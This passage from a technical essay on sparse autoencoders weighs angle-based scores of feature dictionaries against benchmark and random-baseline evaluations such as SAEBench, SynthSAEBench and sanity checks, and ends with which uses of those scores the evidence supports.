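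Their theory connects the penalty to the intervention. If we add $\delta$ to the strength of feature $j$ and read each feature $i$ with its own direction, that reading changes by $\delta c_{ij}$. The total squared spill-over, averaged over features, is

$$\delta^2\,\frac1F\sum_{j}\sum_{i\ne j}c_{ij}^2 ,$$

and Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the model's output that grows with this quantity. But the Welch bound limits how far it can fall. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions it is at least $27.4\,\delta^2$, and random directions already give $28.4\,\delta^2$. A penalty can undo the extra overlap that training creates, but it can get less than 4% below chance.

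*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a related penalty that pushes the encoder row of each top-level feature towards a right angle with the decoder directions of the others. The penalty was meant to prevent several features from representing the same concept, such as "dog". It also greatly reduced the number of dead features, but this is little evidence of whether the remaining features are correct.

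### Objections to scoring by angle

The mean absolute cosine fails the requirement about random baselines. A random dictionary scores about as well as a dictionary of this shape can without special construction, and the stacked copies of the coordinate axes from an earlier section score far better but are useless. Padding a dictionary with dead units can also improve its score. Suppose a dictionary in 2,304 dimensions scores 0.030, and we double its width with dead units that point in random directions. Three quarters of all pairs are now at the chance level, so the score improves to 0.020, although the autoencoder still computes the same thing.

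Chanin and Garriga-Alonso largely avoid this problem because they use the score to compare dictionaries that differ only in $k$. All of these dictionaries had to learn to reconstruct activations, so none could be random. Dead units may still distort such a comparison if their number changes with $k$, so it is safer to leave them out.

Another objection is that related concepts may really have similar directions, as months and weekdays do. If so, the correct dictionary does not have the lowest possible score. Costa and colleagues take this view in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), and designed their matching-pursuit autoencoder to keep different levels of a hierarchy apart while tolerating overlap within a level. The objection is weaker when the score is used to compare values of $k$, because the language model's own overlaps are the same in every run, so a change in the score must come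 from the autoencoder. It still applies to a training penalty, which pushes apart directions that are truly similar as well as those that are wrongly mixed.

Cosines also ignore which features fire together, the gap that effective interference is meant to fill. The assumption that active features are nearly orthogonal can also mislead a design built on it. Lee and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025), choose the number of active features separately for each input, so that the length of the code matches the length of the activation. The two lengths agree if the active directions are at right angles, because then

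$$\Big\|\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2=\sum_i z_i^2 .$$

In the autoencoders that Costa and Tolooshams measured, however, the cross terms still came to 15–25% of the squared length after partly cancelling. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that Lee and colleagues' method tends to produce far more active features than people usually consider practical.

Geometric scores are least defensible for comparing unlike dictionaries. The chance level depends on the number of dimensions, so a raw score mostly reflects the size of the language model. Dividing by the chance level corrects for that but not for the differences between layers, which appeared in earlier measurements of both cosines and leverages. Narrower autoencoders also have a lower best $k$, so using the same $k$ for two widths may mean comparing a good setting with a bad one.

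### Evaluations that don't use angles

The main alternative to measuring geometry is to test what a dictionary can do. SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects such tests for language models, including sparse probing, separating one concept from another, and automatic interpretability. In the last of these, a language model describes each feature and then tries to predict from the description when the feature fires. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) object that SAEBench scores vary too much between runs to reveal small improvements, and that nobody can tell why a dictionary scores badly without knowing the true features.

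Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference dictionary from labelled data. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Three facts about each sentence matter: the name to be predicted, the repeated name and the order in which they appear. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. An activation is approximately the overall average plus one such direction for each of the three facts.

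They tested whether these reconstructions are enough for the model to do the task, whether it fails without them, whether editing a few features changes the relevant fact, and whether the features' descriptions match their effects. The same tests work on an autoencoder, even if its directions don't match the reference. TopK autoencoders and another recent design did about as well as the reference dictionary at separating and editing the facts, but someone has to work out the relevant facts for every task. Chaudhary and Geiger took a similar approach in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024), using a rotation of the activation space, learned for the task, as the standard.

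Makelov and colleagues list geometric measures among the indirect measures whose link to true features is only conjectured. Their tests show that two dictionaries with quite different angles between feature directions can be equally good for controlling the model, so the link may be weak.

SynthSAEBench tests autoencoders on data with known features, on a much larger scale than earlier toy experiments. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, hierarchies and very uneven frequencies, and 34 features are active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 4,096 features, because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer features than the data. Matryoshka autoencoders were the best at recovering the true directions and detecting the features, even though their reconstructions were poor. Their F1 score for detection was about 0.88,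 compared with 0.974 for ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels.

Matching pursuit, by contrast, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved and its recovery got worse, apparently because it used the accidental overlaps to fit the data. A more capable encoder closes the amortisation gap, but the learned features can still be wrong.

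Recovery in these experiments includes both learning the features' directions and detecting when the features are present. When the features' strengths varied more, every design learned more accurate directions but became worse at detection, because weak activity was hard to tell from interference. A score based on angles could, at best, track only the accuracy of the directions.

The benchmark's true directions start out random and then go through a short procedure to reduce their overlap. Afterwards, their average nearest-neighbour cosine is 0.15, about what would be expected by chance. A perfect dictionary would therefore have nearly the same mean absolute cosine as an untrained one, around 0.029.

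Tests of usefulness have their own trouble with random baselines. In Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the baselines are autoencoders in which either the feature directions or the firing patterns stay random. They came close to fully trained autoencoders on three common measures:

| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
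| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The conference version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of the four designs it examined recovered only 7–9% of the true features in a synthetic test, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

These numbers also weaken the support for the geometric score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked the score against sparse probing, where random baselines come within 0.03 of trained autoencoders. Good probing accuracy is therefore a weak sign that the directions are right. It can still show that one value of $k$ is worse than another, which is all their comparison requires.

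Another control uses a random language model instead of a random dictionary. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, autoencoders trained on randomly initialised Pythia models often got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for the trained models. Leverage did distinguish the trained SmolLM2 from its random copy, but the random copy got the better score.

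Such controls can also apply to single features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, which studies a small network that forecasts market volatility, proposes comparing the effect of intervening on a chosen unit with that of intervening on randomly chosen ones. Researchers could test a geometric claim about a feature in a similar way, by comparing it with randomly chosen features.

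### Supported and unsupported uses

For one language model, layer, width and autoencoder design, the evidence best supports using geometry to rule out values of $k$ that are too small. The toy experiments and the probing results agree on this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust the score more for this than for finding the best value, and they recommend combining it with probing where possible. They think it is most needed for models of biology or chemistry, for which labelled probing tasks may not exist, but their tests on trained models all use text.

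Paulo and Belrose found that runs with different seeds agree less at larger $k$. Using the score to choose $k$, and so going from fewer than 100 active features to 200, could therefore improve probing but make individual features less reproducible.

Some evidence also supports constraining the angles between feature directions during training, mainly for reducing absorption and for swapping one name for another. This evidence concerns the effect of a training penalty, and it doesn't imply that the more orthogonal of two dictionaries trained without it is better. For a dictionary trained with the penalty, a low cosine score is no longer independent evidence of quality, so other tests are needed.

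I know of no comparable evidence that mean cosine, coherence or leverage can rank different designs, widths, layers or models. None of them can certify that a dictionary is correct, because random dictionaries can also score well on them. Their ability to rank designs can now be tested with SynthSAEBench, which provides the true features. One could compute the geometric scores of many trained autoencoders and see whether they predict recovery of those features better than reconstruction error does.
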